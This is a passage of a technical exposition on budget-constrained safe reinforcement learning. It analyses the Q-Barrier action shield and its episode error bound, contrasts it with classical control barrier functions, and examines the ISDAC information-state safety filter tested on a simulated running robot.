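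$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi_\theta(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \Big[\lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - B_0}{B_{\max}}\Big]_{[0,\,\lambda_{\max}]},$$

where $B_0$ is the user's budget and the brackets keep the multiplier between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. The weights stay fixed, and one number outside the network changes after each episode. In Dark Room, $\eta$ is 1 and $B_{\max}$ is 15. If the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 8, the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.2. Of two equally likely actions with predicted costs of 2 and 0, the costlier one then has a probability of about 40 percent.

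For a given context, Kwon and colleagues prove that raising $\lambda$ never increases the expected predicted cost of the next action. They do not extend this result to the cost of the whole episode, because different actions lead to different situations. The prediction also covers only one step. For the car that can no longer stop before the wall, the predicted cost stays at zero until impact, so A-Lag would not penalise the acceleration that made the crash unavoidable.

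## Checking each action against the remaining budget: the Q-Barrier and its error bound

A-Lag penalises only the predicted cost of the next step, and SCARED (Moeini et al.) relies on training to make the policy more cautious as its budget runs down. Neither has a run-time rule that compares the remaining budget with the likely total cost of the chosen action. In an unfamiliar task, a policy with 3 units of budget left may still favour an action that leads to a cost of 6.

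Kwon and colleagues add this comparison to SCARED with a shield called the Q-Barrier. Before each action, the shield predicts the cost of the rest of the episode and subtracts it from the remaining budget. The subtraction is valid in every task, but the prediction is less reliable because it comes from a frozen network trained on the same tasks as the policy.

Other recent methods also restrict actions based on the remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) computes in advance whether a given remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would leave too little. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the immediate cost of each action, with a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and time. The Q-Barrier does not limit the cost of a single step. With 10 units left, it accepts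 an action with a predicted cost of 9, even if the whole cost would come in one step. It therefore aims to control total cost and does not provide state-wise safety.

### Predicting what an action will cost

The Q-Barrier starts with an encoder, a network that compresses the context and the current state into a list of numbers called the latent state. Two small networks then turn the latent state into one version for the policy and another, $z_t$, for the safety predictions. Although every weight stays fixed, $z_t$ changes as the context grows.

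A cost critic reads $z_t$ and a possible action $a$, and predicts the cost-to-go. Suppose the context shows that a move to the right from the present cell incurred a cost in the last episode. A good critic then predicts a higher cost for that move than it did before. The shield uses four critics and takes the highest prediction:

$$\hat Q^+(z_t, a) = \max_{i}\, \hat Q_i(z_t, a).$$

If the four critics predict costs of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.4, the shield uses 2.0, so one low estimate can't make a dangerous action look safe. The maximum gives no protection when all four critics underestimate the cost, which can easily happen in an unfamiliar task because they share an encoder and learned from the same data.

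As in SCARED, the critics learn discounted costs, here with a discount factor of 0.999. A cost 75 steps away therefore has a weight of 93 percent, and one 200 steps away has a weight of 82 percent. The remaining budget is not discounted, so even a perfectly trained critic slightly understates distant costs relative to the budget.

A second feature of the training has the opposite effect. The critic predicts the cost of taking an action and then following the base policy without the shield. If the base policy would run into hazards that the shield would avoid, the prediction is too high, and the shield may discourage an action that is within the remaining budget.

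*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in safety filters for robots that work from camera images. A critic trained only on the behaviour of a cautious backup policy gives poor estimates for the actions of the policy that performs the task. The Q-Barrier partly avoids this because its critics learn from the policy whose actions they will judge. In the continuous-control tasks, however, Kwon and colleagues collected training data with only one proposed action per step, so the shield could not alter any choice. At deployment, the shield can change the agent's actions, which may lead it into situations that were rare in the training data.

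The system also has a latent dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. This model is used only in training, where its errors push the encoder to keep information about the effects of actions. At deployment, the shield computes $z_t$ and uses the critics to evaluate each action under consideration. Unlike the barrier check for the trolley, it does not simulate future steps.

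### Soft reweighting and hard filtering

The barrier value of an action, or its margin, is the remaining budget minus the predicted cost:

$$b_t(a) = B_t - \hat Q^+(z_t, a).$$

A negative margin means that the critics predict the action will exceed the budget. When there are only a few possible actions, as in Dark Room, the shield computes the margin of each one. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it draws eight candidates from the policy and checks only those.

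The main version of the Q-Barrier is a soft shield. It gives each candidate the weight

$$w_t(a) = \rho_t(a)\, \exp\!\big(-[-b_t(a)]_+\big)$$

and divides by the sum of the weights to get probabilities. For a short list of actions, $\rho_t(a)$ is the probability that the frozen policy gives to $a$. For sampled candidates it is 1, because the policy's favourite actions already appear more often in the sample. The exponential is 1 for any action within budget. It is 0.37 for an action predicted to exceed the budget by 1, and 0.05 for an excess of 3.

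The hard shield removes every candidate with a negative margin and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If all the margins are negative, it chooses the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. With a remaining budget of 3 and predicted costs of 4, 5 and 7, it would choose the action with a predicted cost of 4.

Consider a remaining budget of 3 and three actions with predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6.

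| Predicted cost | Margin | Frozen policy | Soft shield | Hard shield | Soft shield, budget × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |

The soft weights are $0.2$, $0.5e^{-1} = 0.184$ and $0.3e^{-3} = 0.015$. The frozen policy would choose an over-budget action 80 percent of the time. The soft shield reduces this to 50 percent, mostly by making the action furthest over budget less likely, and the hard shield reduces it to zero.

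Even with the soft penalty, an over-budget action can remain likely if the policy strongly favors it. If the policy gives 99 percent to an action that exceeds the budget by 3 and 1 percent to one that fits, the soft shield still takes the over-budget action 83 percent of the time. Kwon and colleagues accept this because the critics can be wrong. Under the hard rule, a small error can move an action across the threshold and change its probability from zero to one, while under the soft rule it changes the probability only a little. They report that the two versions performed similarly in most of their tasks.

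Both versions can choose only from the candidate actions. Suppose only 5 percent of the actions a robot's policy proposes fit within the remaining budget. The chance that none of eight independent proposals fits is $0.95^8$, or about 66 percent. With 32 proposals it falls to 19 percent, but each step then requires four times as many critic evaluations.

The remaining budget also stops affecting the soft shield's probabilities when every candidate exceeds it. Each weight then equals $\rho_t(a)\,e^{B_t}e^{-\hat Q^+(z_t,a)}$, and the factor $e^{B_t}$ is the same for all candidates, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. The agent therefore favours actions with lower $\hat Q^+$ to the same degree whether it is about to exceed its budget by 1 or by 20.

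### The budget that the deployed shield uses

The experiments use a more permissive comparison than the margin above. The deployed shield multiplies the remaining budget by a factor $\alpha$ and compares predicted costs with the result:

$$\tilde b_t(a) = \alpha\, s_C\, [B_t]_+ - s_C\,\hat Q^+(z_t,a).$$

The scale $s_C$ converts costs into the units used to train the critics. Kwon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5 in the robot navigation tasks and 1.25 in the others. Their pseudocode also includes a safety margin that would lower the threshold, but they set it to zero.

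The last column of the table applies a factor of 1.5 with $s_C = 1$. This raises the threshold from 3 to 4.5, so the action with a predicted cost of 4 passes without penalty. The soft shield then takes an action whose predicted cost exceeds the actual budget 74 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the unshielded policy. The hard shield would do so 71 percent of the time. The navigation tasks use this factor of 1.5, and the shield there samples its candidates and gives them equal initial weight. Ten candidates would produce the same figures if two had a predicted cost of 2, five had 4 and three had 6. In Dark Room, where the factor is 1.25, the probabilities for predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6 would be 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05.

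The extra allowance shrinks as the agent uses its budget. Suppose an episode starts with a budget of 10 and the factor is 1.5. An action with a predicted total cost of 15 just passes. If the agent then incurs a cost of 4, the remaining budget is 6 and the threshold falls to 9. If the original prediction was right, the plan still has a cost of 11 to come, so it no longer passes. When the budget reaches zero, so does the threshold. The factor therefore makes the shield block such a plan later, but doesn't stop it from doing so. The delay is harmless if the agent can still change course, but an early choice may already have made the later costs unavoidable.

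The scale $s_C$ also controls how strongly the soft shield suppresses over-budget actions. With a scale of 1, an excess of one unit of cost multiplies an action's weight by 0.37. With a scale of 10, it would multiply the weight by 0.00005, making soft reweighting almost the same as hard filtering. Knowing only that a shield is soft therefore gives little idea of how often over-budget actions get through.

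### What one step can do to the margin

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how much the margin can fall in one step. The bound concerns the analysed margin $b_t$, without the factor $\alpha$. Let $\hat V_t(z)$ be the lowest predicted cost among the candidates at step $t$, so that the best margin available is

$$b_t^\star = B_t - \hat V_t(z_t).$$

If $b_t^\star$ is nonnegative, the critics expect that at least one candidate will keep the episode within budget. The theorem bounds the best margin at the next step, given the action $a_t$ that the agent actually took:

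$$b_{t+1}^\star \;\ge\; b_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon.$$

The critic error is

$$\Delta_t = \big[\,C_{t+1} + \hat V_{t+1}\big(f(z_t,a_t)\big) - \hat Q^+(z_t,a_t)\,\big]_+ ,$$

where $f(z_t,a_t)$ is the next latent state according to the dynamics model. This error is positive when the cost just incurred, plus the lowest cost now predicted for the rest, exceeds what the critics predicted one step earlier. The other term concerns the dynamics model. The theorem assumes that the predicted latent state is never more than a distance $\varepsilon$ from the actual one, and that moving the latent state by some distance changes the critics' prediction by at most $L$ times that distance.

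The proof is short. The remaining budget falls by $C_{t+1}$, so $b_{t+1}^\star = B_t - C_{t+1} - \hat V_{t+1}(z_{t+1})$. Adding and subtracting the same two quantities gives

$$b_{t+1}^\star = b_t(a_t) + \Big(\hat Q^+(z_t,a_t) - C_{t+1} - \hat V_{t+1}(f)\Big) + \Big(\hat V_{t+1}(f) - \hat V_{t+1}(z_{t+1})\Big),$$

with $f$ short for $f(z_t,a_t)$. By the definition of the critic error, the first bracket is at least $-\Delta_t$. The second is at least $-L\varepsilon$, because the lowest of several predictions can't change faster than the predictions themselves.

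For example, suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the chosen action has a predicted cost of 2, so its margin is 1. The action incurs a cost of 1, which reduces the budget to 2. The lowest predicted cost among the next candidate actions is 1.4 at the latent state the model predicted and 1.5 at the actual latent state. The critic error is $1 + 1.4 - 2 = 0.4$, and the wrong latent state adds $1.5 - 1.4 = 0.1$. The new best margin is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, which is the old margin of 1 minus the two errors.

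Even a perfect critic can have critic errors. In the Dark Room layout with 25 obstacles spread evenly over 80 cells, an unvisited cell is hazardous with a probability of about 31 percent, so a perfect critic would add about 0.31 to its prediction for entering one. If the cell turns out to be hazardous, the cost is 1 and the critic error is about 0.69, assuming that the prediction for the rest of the episode is unchanged. If the cell is clear, the critic overestimated by 0.31, but the bound sets negative errors to zero. The average critic error is therefore about 0.21 for each new cell, or 1.7 over eight new cells. Sampling can also add to the critic error. If a low-cost action exists at the next step but none of the eight candidates is close to it, $\hat V_{t+1}$ rises, and the rise counts as critic error in the theorem.

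The term $L\varepsilon$ is avoidable, since the shield doesn't use the dynamics model when it acts. If $\Delta_t$ is defined with the actual next latent state instead of the predicted one, the second bracket disappears and the bound needs neither of the two assumptions. The resulting error is never larger than the original $\Delta_t + L\varepsilon$. Splitting the error into two terms is useful mainly for diagnosis, because it separates errors in predicting cost from errors in predicting how the latent state will change.

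### Adding up the errors over an episode

The one-step bound starts from the margin of the action taken, but it ends with the best margin at the next step. To chain the steps together, Kwon and colleagues define the selection gap, the difference between the predicted cost of the chosen action and that of the cheapest candidate:

$$S_t = \hat Q^+(z_t,a_t) - \hat V_t(z_t) \ge 0.$$

Since $b_t(a_t) = b_t^\star - S_t$, the one-step bound becomes

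$$b_{t+1}^\star \ge b_t^\star - (S_t + \Delta_t + L\varepsilon).$$

Adding this up from the first step to the last, all the intermediate margins cancel. At the end of the episode there is no future cost, so the final margin is simply the unspent budget, $\delta - G_c(\tau)$. This gives the episode bound:

$$G_c(\tau) \;\le\; \delta - b_0^\star + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(S_t + \Delta_t + L\varepsilon\big).$$

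Suppose the budget is 10 and the lowest predicted cost of any first action is 6, so the initial margin is 4. If the selection gap averages 0.05 per step, the critic error is 0.02 and the latent term is 0.01, the total loss is 0.08 per step, or 6 over 75 steps. The bound on the episode's cost is therefore $10 - 4 + 6 = 12$, which is over budget.

How much this matters depends on how long the episode is relative to the budget. The next table uses an assumed total error of 0.1 per step and the episode lengths and budgets from Kwon and colleagues' experiments. In their running tasks, a simulated animal-like robot has to move at a set speed.

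| Tasks | Steps per episode | Budgets tested | Total error at 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 30 | 1 to 15 | 3 |
| Robot navigation | 75 | 10 to 50 | 7.5 |
| Running | 200 | 0 to 5 | 20 |

In the running tasks, an error of 0.1 per step adds up to four times the largest budget. This is a worst-case bound, so the agent wouldn't necessarily exceed its budget by that much, but a guarantee that loose would be useless.

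The selection gap can be large even when the shield works as intended. If the remaining budget is 10 and two actions have predicted costs of 0 and 2, both fit, so the soft shield leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. If the agent then takes the higher-cost action because it has a higher reward, the bound adds 2 to the possible cost. An agent that uses its budget to earn reward therefore has a looser bound than one that always takes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

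The budget $\delta$ also cancels out of the bound. Because $b_0^\star = \delta - \hat V_0(z_0)$, the bound on the episode's cost is $\hat V_0(z_0)$, the lowest cost predicted at the start, plus the sum of the errors. The derivation does not depend on the soft or the hard rule, so the inequality also holds for an agent with no shield. It holds even for a critic with random weights, although the errors would then be large. The shield can improve the bound by choosing actions with smaller selection gaps, but the theorem does not show how small it makes them, so the evidence that the shield helps has to come from experiments.

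Other shields with learned critics have bounds that depend on prediction errors in much the same way. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) mixes the policy's choice with the action that has the lowest predicted cost, using that action just often enough to bring the average predicted cost down to the budget. In the example with costs of 2, 4 and 6, the policy's average is 4.2. Ignoring discounting, a shield of this kind would switch to the cheapest action 55 percent of the time, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.23 and 0.14 and an average of exactly 3. The soft Q-Barrier has no target average, and its average in this example is 3.07, or 3.65 with the factor of 1.5.

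For ProSh, the expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.1, the extra term is 20. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the episode length, so a small error again grows with the horizon.

*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that appears much tighter. Its method trains a robot hand with two policies, a fixed guide and an online policy that is still learning. At each step it compares the predicted cost of each policy's proposed action with the remaining budget. If neither fits, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost, as the hard Q-Barrier does. For an action that passes the check, the cost so far plus the expected cost of the rest of the episode is at most the budget plus one critic error. But this bound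 covers a single decision, and it holds only if the online policy makes every later choice. Each further action taken from the guide can add two critic errors to the expected cost, plus any extra cost that the designer allows the guide. With a critic error of 0.1, the errors from thirty such actions could add 6.

### Why the bound is not a certificate

A safety certificate would guarantee before deployment that the cost will stay within some limit. The episode bound can't provide this guarantee because its errors aren't known in advance. The critic error $\Delta_t$ depends on the cost that arrives and on the next set of candidates, so it can be computed only after the action. The limits $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are assumptions about the agent's trajectories, and they may not hold in a new task. Measurements from past tasks can suggest how large the errors tend to be, but a measured average doesn't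 limit the errors in the next task, and Kwon and colleagues found large differences between their tasks.

Both shields can also take actions with negative margins. The soft shield sometimes does so even when an action with a nonnegative margin is available. The hard shield does so only when it finds no such candidate, and then even the candidate with the largest margin may be far over budget. If the chosen action does have a nonnegative margin, the best margin at the next step is only guaranteed to be at least $-\Delta_t - L\varepsilon$, which can be negative.

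The deployed shield also checks a different margin from the one in the theorem. With a remaining budget of 3 and a factor of 1.5, an action with a predicted cost of 4 has a deployed margin of 0.5 and an analysed margin of −1. With this factor, an action that passes the deployed check can have an analysed margin as low as $-0.5B_t$. The critics learn discounted costs, while the theorem's margins and critic errors are undiscounted. The episode bound still holds for whatever actions the deployed shield takes, but passing the deployed check doesn't guarantee that the analysed margin is positive. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety", meaning the safety of the shielded agent throughout its interaction with the environment.

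A similar check can support a guarantee if the agent has a trustworthy policy to fall back on. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let an agent take an exploratory action only if the cost so far, plus a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following a known cautious policy, is below the budget. Otherwise the cautious policy acts. They prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. The critical difference from the Q-Barrier is that the agent predicts the cost of a fallback it can actually follow to finish the episode. The Q-Barrier's fallback is only the best of the actions that the frozen policy happened to propose.

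Wendl and colleagues' proof requires a good deal of prior knowledge. The cautious policy must satisfy the constraint in every environment that is plausible under the initial model. The model must also give a reliable range for its errors, and the designer must know limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change. The agent updates its model between episodes, so it is not frozen. An ICRL agent that can wait without incurring cost has a cautious policy of this kind, but a robot that is already moving may not.

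### How a classical barrier differs

The Q-Barrier differs in structure from the barriers of control theory, however accurate its predictions are. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Control Barrier Functions* that a controller which obeys the barrier condition keeps the system in the safe set and draws it back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

This pull back towards safety prevents errors from accumulating. Suppose an unexpected disturbance lowers the barrier value $h$ by at most $d$ at every step. The discrete-time barrier condition then weakens to

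$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t) - d,$$

and a system that starts in the safe set always satisfies $h(x_t) \ge -d/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.25$ and $d = 0.1$, the value never falls below −0.4, whether the system runs for 75 steps or 75,000. Each step shrinks the effect of earlier disturbances by a quarter, so old errors fade. In the Q-Barrier's recursion, by contrast, nothing shrinks the earlier errors. A loss of 0.1 per step takes a best margin that starts at zero down to as low as −7.5 after 75 steps.

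This is because a budget measures accumulated harm. A car that has drifted too close to the edge of the road can steer back, but an agent that has incurred a cost of 4 can't undo it within the episode, however well it acts afterwards. A better critic would reduce the errors, but the agent still couldn't recover any budget it had already used.

The classical violation has a fixed limit, so an engineer can allow for it in advance. If the trolley could end up 0.4 metres beyond the boundary, the engineer can place the boundary 0.4 metres before the drop. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) develops this idea for systems with bounded disturbances. The barrier value stays above a fixed level, which is lower when the disturbances are larger. A comparable reserve for the Q-Barrier would have to cover the whole episode's errors. With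 an error of 0.1 per step, a 75-step navigation task would need a reserve of 7.5 out of a budget of 10.

The classical guarantee also has strict conditions. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) prove safety and recovery for systems with known linear dynamics. The recovery proof requires a larger set around the safe one, in which the controller still has enough power to resist disturbances and bring the system back. They tested their filter on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the slowest computation took about 28 microseconds. Engineers know such a motor's equations and current limits before they build the filter.

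An engineer who doesn't know the barrier can train a network to represent it. But Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, note that learned filters lack the guarantees of verified ones and become unreliable in states unlike their training data. They therefore train the barrier to give lower values to unfamiliar states, so the filter steers the system away from them. This is harder for an ICRL agent in a new task, because the hazards can be arranged in an unfamiliar way even when the agent's coordinates are familiar.

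## Judging safety from the state and from beliefs about the task

When the hazards change from task to task but the coordinates stay the same, a safety check has to use information about the task from the context as well as the agent's state. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) proposes estimating the probability that the agent will never enter an unsafe state, given its physical state and its beliefs about the task.

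Li and colleagues object to CMDPs because any limit on expected total cost above zero allows the agent to break the safety rule at particular states. Their own measure, the probability that a run never enters an unsafe state, is also an expectation, so the two methods differ in what they average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a common version of the state constraint, which limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. Without discounting, this number is 1 for both a policy that spends one step in an unsafe state in every run and a policy that spends 50 steps in unsafe states in 2 percent of runs and none in the rest. Li and colleagues' measure gives the first policy 0 and the second 0.98, because it counts a run as failed at its first unsafe state and ignores what happens afterwards.

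### The information state

Each task $z$ has a constraint function $h_z(x)$, and a state $x$ is safe if $h_z(x) \ge 0$. After every action $a$, the agent observes the reward, the next state and the value of $h_z$ at that state. This value can carry more information than a cost of 0 or 1. For example, if $h_z$ measures the distance to the nearest hazard, its value falls as the agent approaches, so the agent can learn about the hazard without touching it.

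The agent's belief $b_t(z)$ is the probability of task $z$ given the context so far. It starts from a prior distribution over tasks, and Bayes' rule updates it after each observation $o_{t+1}$:

$$b_{t+1}(z) = \frac{O_z(o_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'} O_{z'}(o_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)\,b_t(z')}.$$

Here $O_z(o_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t)$ is the probability of that observation if the task is $z$. Suppose a floor is equally likely to be dry or icy, and a braking robot slides 10 percent of the time on a dry floor and 70 percent on ice. If the robot slides, the probability of ice rises to $0.35/(0.35+0.05)$, or 87.5 percent. If it stops without sliding, the probability of ice falls to 25 percent.

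Li and colleagues combine the physical state and the belief into the information state, $s_t = (x_t, b_t)$. Suppose the robot then reaches a narrow bridge, which it always crosses safely when dry but only 20 percent of the time when icy. Its chance of crossing safely is $0.125 + 0.875 \times 0.2$, or 30 percent, after a slide and 80 percent after a clean stop. The robot may have the same position and speed in both cases, so the physical state alone can't determine its chance of crossing safely.

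The belief summarises everything in the context that the agent needs for its decision. It can do this for safety because the agent gets a constraint reading at every step, which shows whether it has stayed safe so far. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) studies controllers that lack this information. They must track the probability that every earlier state was safe, as well as a probability distribution over the present state.

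### The probability of staying safe

Let $g(s)$ be 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it is not. The safety value of taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$ is

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = P(\text{no unsafe state is ever entered}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty} g(s_t)\Big].$$

The product is 1 if the whole run is safe, and a single unsafe state makes it 0. For the best possible policy, Li and colleagues prove the Bellman equation

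$$Q_h^*(s,a) = g(s)\sum_{o} O(o\mid s,a)\,V_h^*\big(F(s,a,o)\big), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \max_a Q_h^*(s,a).$$

$O(o\mid s,a)$ is the probability of the observation, averaged over the belief, and $F(s,a,o)$ is the next information state. The equation therefore accounts for both where the agent will be and what it will have learned.

Take the fork with one hazard, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. An agent with no way to tell the sides apart is safe only half the time. Now give it a third action, inspecting the fork, which reveals the hazard's location but has a 2 percent chance of leading to an unsafe state. Assume that the agent must eventually choose a side, and that it is safe for ever once it has passed the hazard. The safety values of the three actions are:

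| Probability that the hazard is on the left | Go left | Go right | Inspect, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Inspecting is far better than guessing when the odds are even, but an agent that is already 99 percent sure does better to go straight to the other side. The designer doesn't need to add an exploration bonus, because information raises the safety value whenever it is likely to improve a later choice. If the calculation kept the belief at even odds after the inspection, inspecting would be worth $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$, slightly less than guessing.

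Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, describe planners that make this kind of mistake. In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door gives a reward of 100, opening the tiger's door gives 0, and listening gives -1 but reveals where the tiger is. Listening first yields a total of 99, while guessing yields 50 on average. Planners that assume their uncertainty will never change, or will disappear after the next action, never listen.

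An agent that can wait without risk has no safety reason to inspect, because waiting has a safety value of 1. Its incentive to inspect is the reward for getting past the fork. If the agent may take only actions with a safety value of at least 0.95, it can inspect but not guess. If the threshold is 0.99, it can do neither and waits forever. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses one controller to seek information and a separate safety filter to correct that controller's actions when they are too risky.

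### Why the value function needs a discount

The Bellman equation is correct, but it can have several solutions. Suppose an agent can wait safely for ever, while its only other action has a safety value of 0.5. The true value of waiting is 1, but the equation requires only that

$$Q(\text{wait}) = \max\{Q(\text{wait}),\, 0.5\},$$

which holds for any value of at least 0.5. If a network estimates 0.8, the update returns 0.8 and the error remains. A value of zero for every state and action also satisfies the full equation. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) notes that the true safety probability is the greatest solution between 0 and 1, but an ordinary learning update does not search for the greatest one. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, describe the mirror image of this problem. When the aim is to reach a target, the true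 probability is the least solution, and a learner can wrongly prefer an action that keeps it in place for ever.

Li and colleagues introduce a safety discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1:

$$Q_{h,\gamma_h}^*(s,a) = (1-\gamma_h)\,g(s) + \gamma_h\, g(s)\sum_o O(o\mid s,a)\,V_{h,\gamma_h}^*\big(F(s,a,o)\big).$$

With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an estimate of 0.8 for waiting becomes $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.802$. Repeated updates bring it to 1, the only solution. Li and colleagues prove that each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma_h$, so the discounted equation always has a single solution. Convergence can be slow, since halving an error may take 69 updates at $\gamma_h = 0.99$. *λ-Reachability* (2026) instead learns from rollouts of random length, and its estimates of the safe region for humanoid robots were more accurate than those from one-step updates.

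The discounted value is also a probability. Suppose the episode has a chance of $1-\gamma_h$ of ending after each step, whatever the agent does. Then $Q_{h,\gamma_h}$ is the probability that the agent stays safe until the episode ends. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, it ends after 99 further steps on average. For a car that is certain to hit a wall in ten steps, the value is about 0.10, the chance that the episode ends before the crash. The safety value therefore falls before the impact, whereas A-Lag predicts cost only one step ahead.

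Discounted values overstate long-run safety because they give distant dangers less weight. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance of entering an unsafe state at every step. It will eventually fail, so its undiscounted safety value is zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 0.91, while its actual chance of staying safe for 200 steps is 82 percent. Li and colleagues prove that the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches the undiscounted one as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, but training requires $\gamma_h$ to be below 1. For problems with finitely many states, Xuan and Wang use discounted values only to find the states that can never reach the target. They set those states' probabilities of reaching it to zero, then solve the undiscounted equation for the rest. This is much harder in information space, where every possible belief creates another state.

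### From a safety value to an action

Li and colleagues' practical method is Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC). Exact beliefs usually take too much computation, so ISDAC uses an encoder from PEARL, the method that Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. The encoder takes the context as input and outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over $\xi$, a short list of numbers that represents the task. ISDAC draws one sample of $\xi$ and passes it to a task actor, which is trained to maximize reward, and a safety actor, which is trained to maximize the safety value. Each actor has its own pair of critics. All the weights are frozen at deployment.

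At each step, the task actor proposes an action. If the safety critics' lower estimate for that action is below $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small tolerance, the safety actor's action replaces the proposed one. Unlike the Q-Barrier, which chooses among the policy's own proposals, this filter has a fallback trained specifically for safety. But the filter doesn't check the fallback action, whose estimate may also be below the threshold.

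The filter also doesn't keep track of risks already taken. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05, and each action proposed by the task actor has a 1 percent chance of immediate failure but is otherwise followed by a perfectly safe fallback. Each action has a safety value of about 0.99 and passes. If the task actor takes 75 of them in a row, the agent gets through the episode safely only 47 percent of the time. The safety value covers one action followed by the safety actor, so a high value doesn't limit the total risk when the task actor keeps acting.

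The safety value also shapes the task actor, which is trained to maximise its estimated return plus $\lambda Q_h$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average safety value of the actor's actions is below $1-\delta$. The same multiplier applies to all sampled states, so safe states can offset risky ones. With $\delta = 0.05$, values of 0.92 in half the states and 1 in the other half average 0.96, so the multiplier would decrease even though half the actions fall below the threshold. This resembles the averaging that Li and colleagues criticise in CMDPs, although the filter then checks each action separately.

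A more serious departure from the theory is in how the safety critics learn. Their training target is

$$(1-\gamma_h)\,g + \gamma_h\, g\, Q_h(x', a', \xi),$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the safety actor's choice there. In the Bellman equation, the belief changes after each observation. In this target, the same sample $\xi$ describes the task before and after the action, so the critics get no direct credit for what the agent learns.

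In the fork example, if $\xi$ represents a definite guess that the hazard is on the left, the critics would assign a value of 1 to going right and 0.98 to inspecting. The filter would approve going right, although the guess is wrong half the time. If $\xi$ represents complete uncertainty, the critics would assign 0.5 to guessing and 0.49 to inspecting, ignoring the discount. In both cases the agent has no safety reason to inspect, unless the result is visible in the next physical state. The value function in the theorems rewards gathering information, but ISDAC's critics don't fully learn that function.

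A policy can instead take the whole distribution over $\xi$ as input, as Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) proposed in *VariBAD*. They compared strategies for finding an unknown goal on a grid over six episodes of 15 steps. The best possible strategy under uncertainty searched the grid systematically, and from the second episode onwards it matched an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD, which gives its policy the mean and spread of the distribution, matched that agent from the third episode. A strategy that repeatedly picked one possible goal and went straight there needed all six episodes. These experiments measured only reward, but giving a safety critic the whole distribution would let it distinguish a confident guess from an uncertain one.

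### Tests on a running robot

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, in two sets of tasks.

| | Forward or backward | Target speed |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between tasks | Direction of travel | Target speed, drawn from 0 to 3 |
| Speed limit | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Tasks | 2 | 100 for training, 30 for testing |
| Conflict between reward and safety | In both tasks | When the target is above 1.5 |

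In the second set, a robot with a target speed of 3 must move at least 1.5 below it to stay within the limit, so it loses at least 1.5 in reward at every step. With a target of 1, the robot can match the target exactly and still be safe.

The baselines were PEARL, which has no safety mechanism, and PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a limit on expected cost. Li and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and counted the unsafe steps in each test episode. They report learning curves but no table of final scores. PEARL earned high returns but often broke the speed limit. PEARL-Lagrangian broke it less often, but its violations did not approach zero. ISDAC kept violations near zero and earned competitive returns in both sets of tasks, and it performed about as well as PEARL for low target speeds. Li and colleagues left out methods that adapt by changing the policy's weights, such as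 the one in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025), because they could not get these methods to perform satisfactorily with the same amount of interaction.

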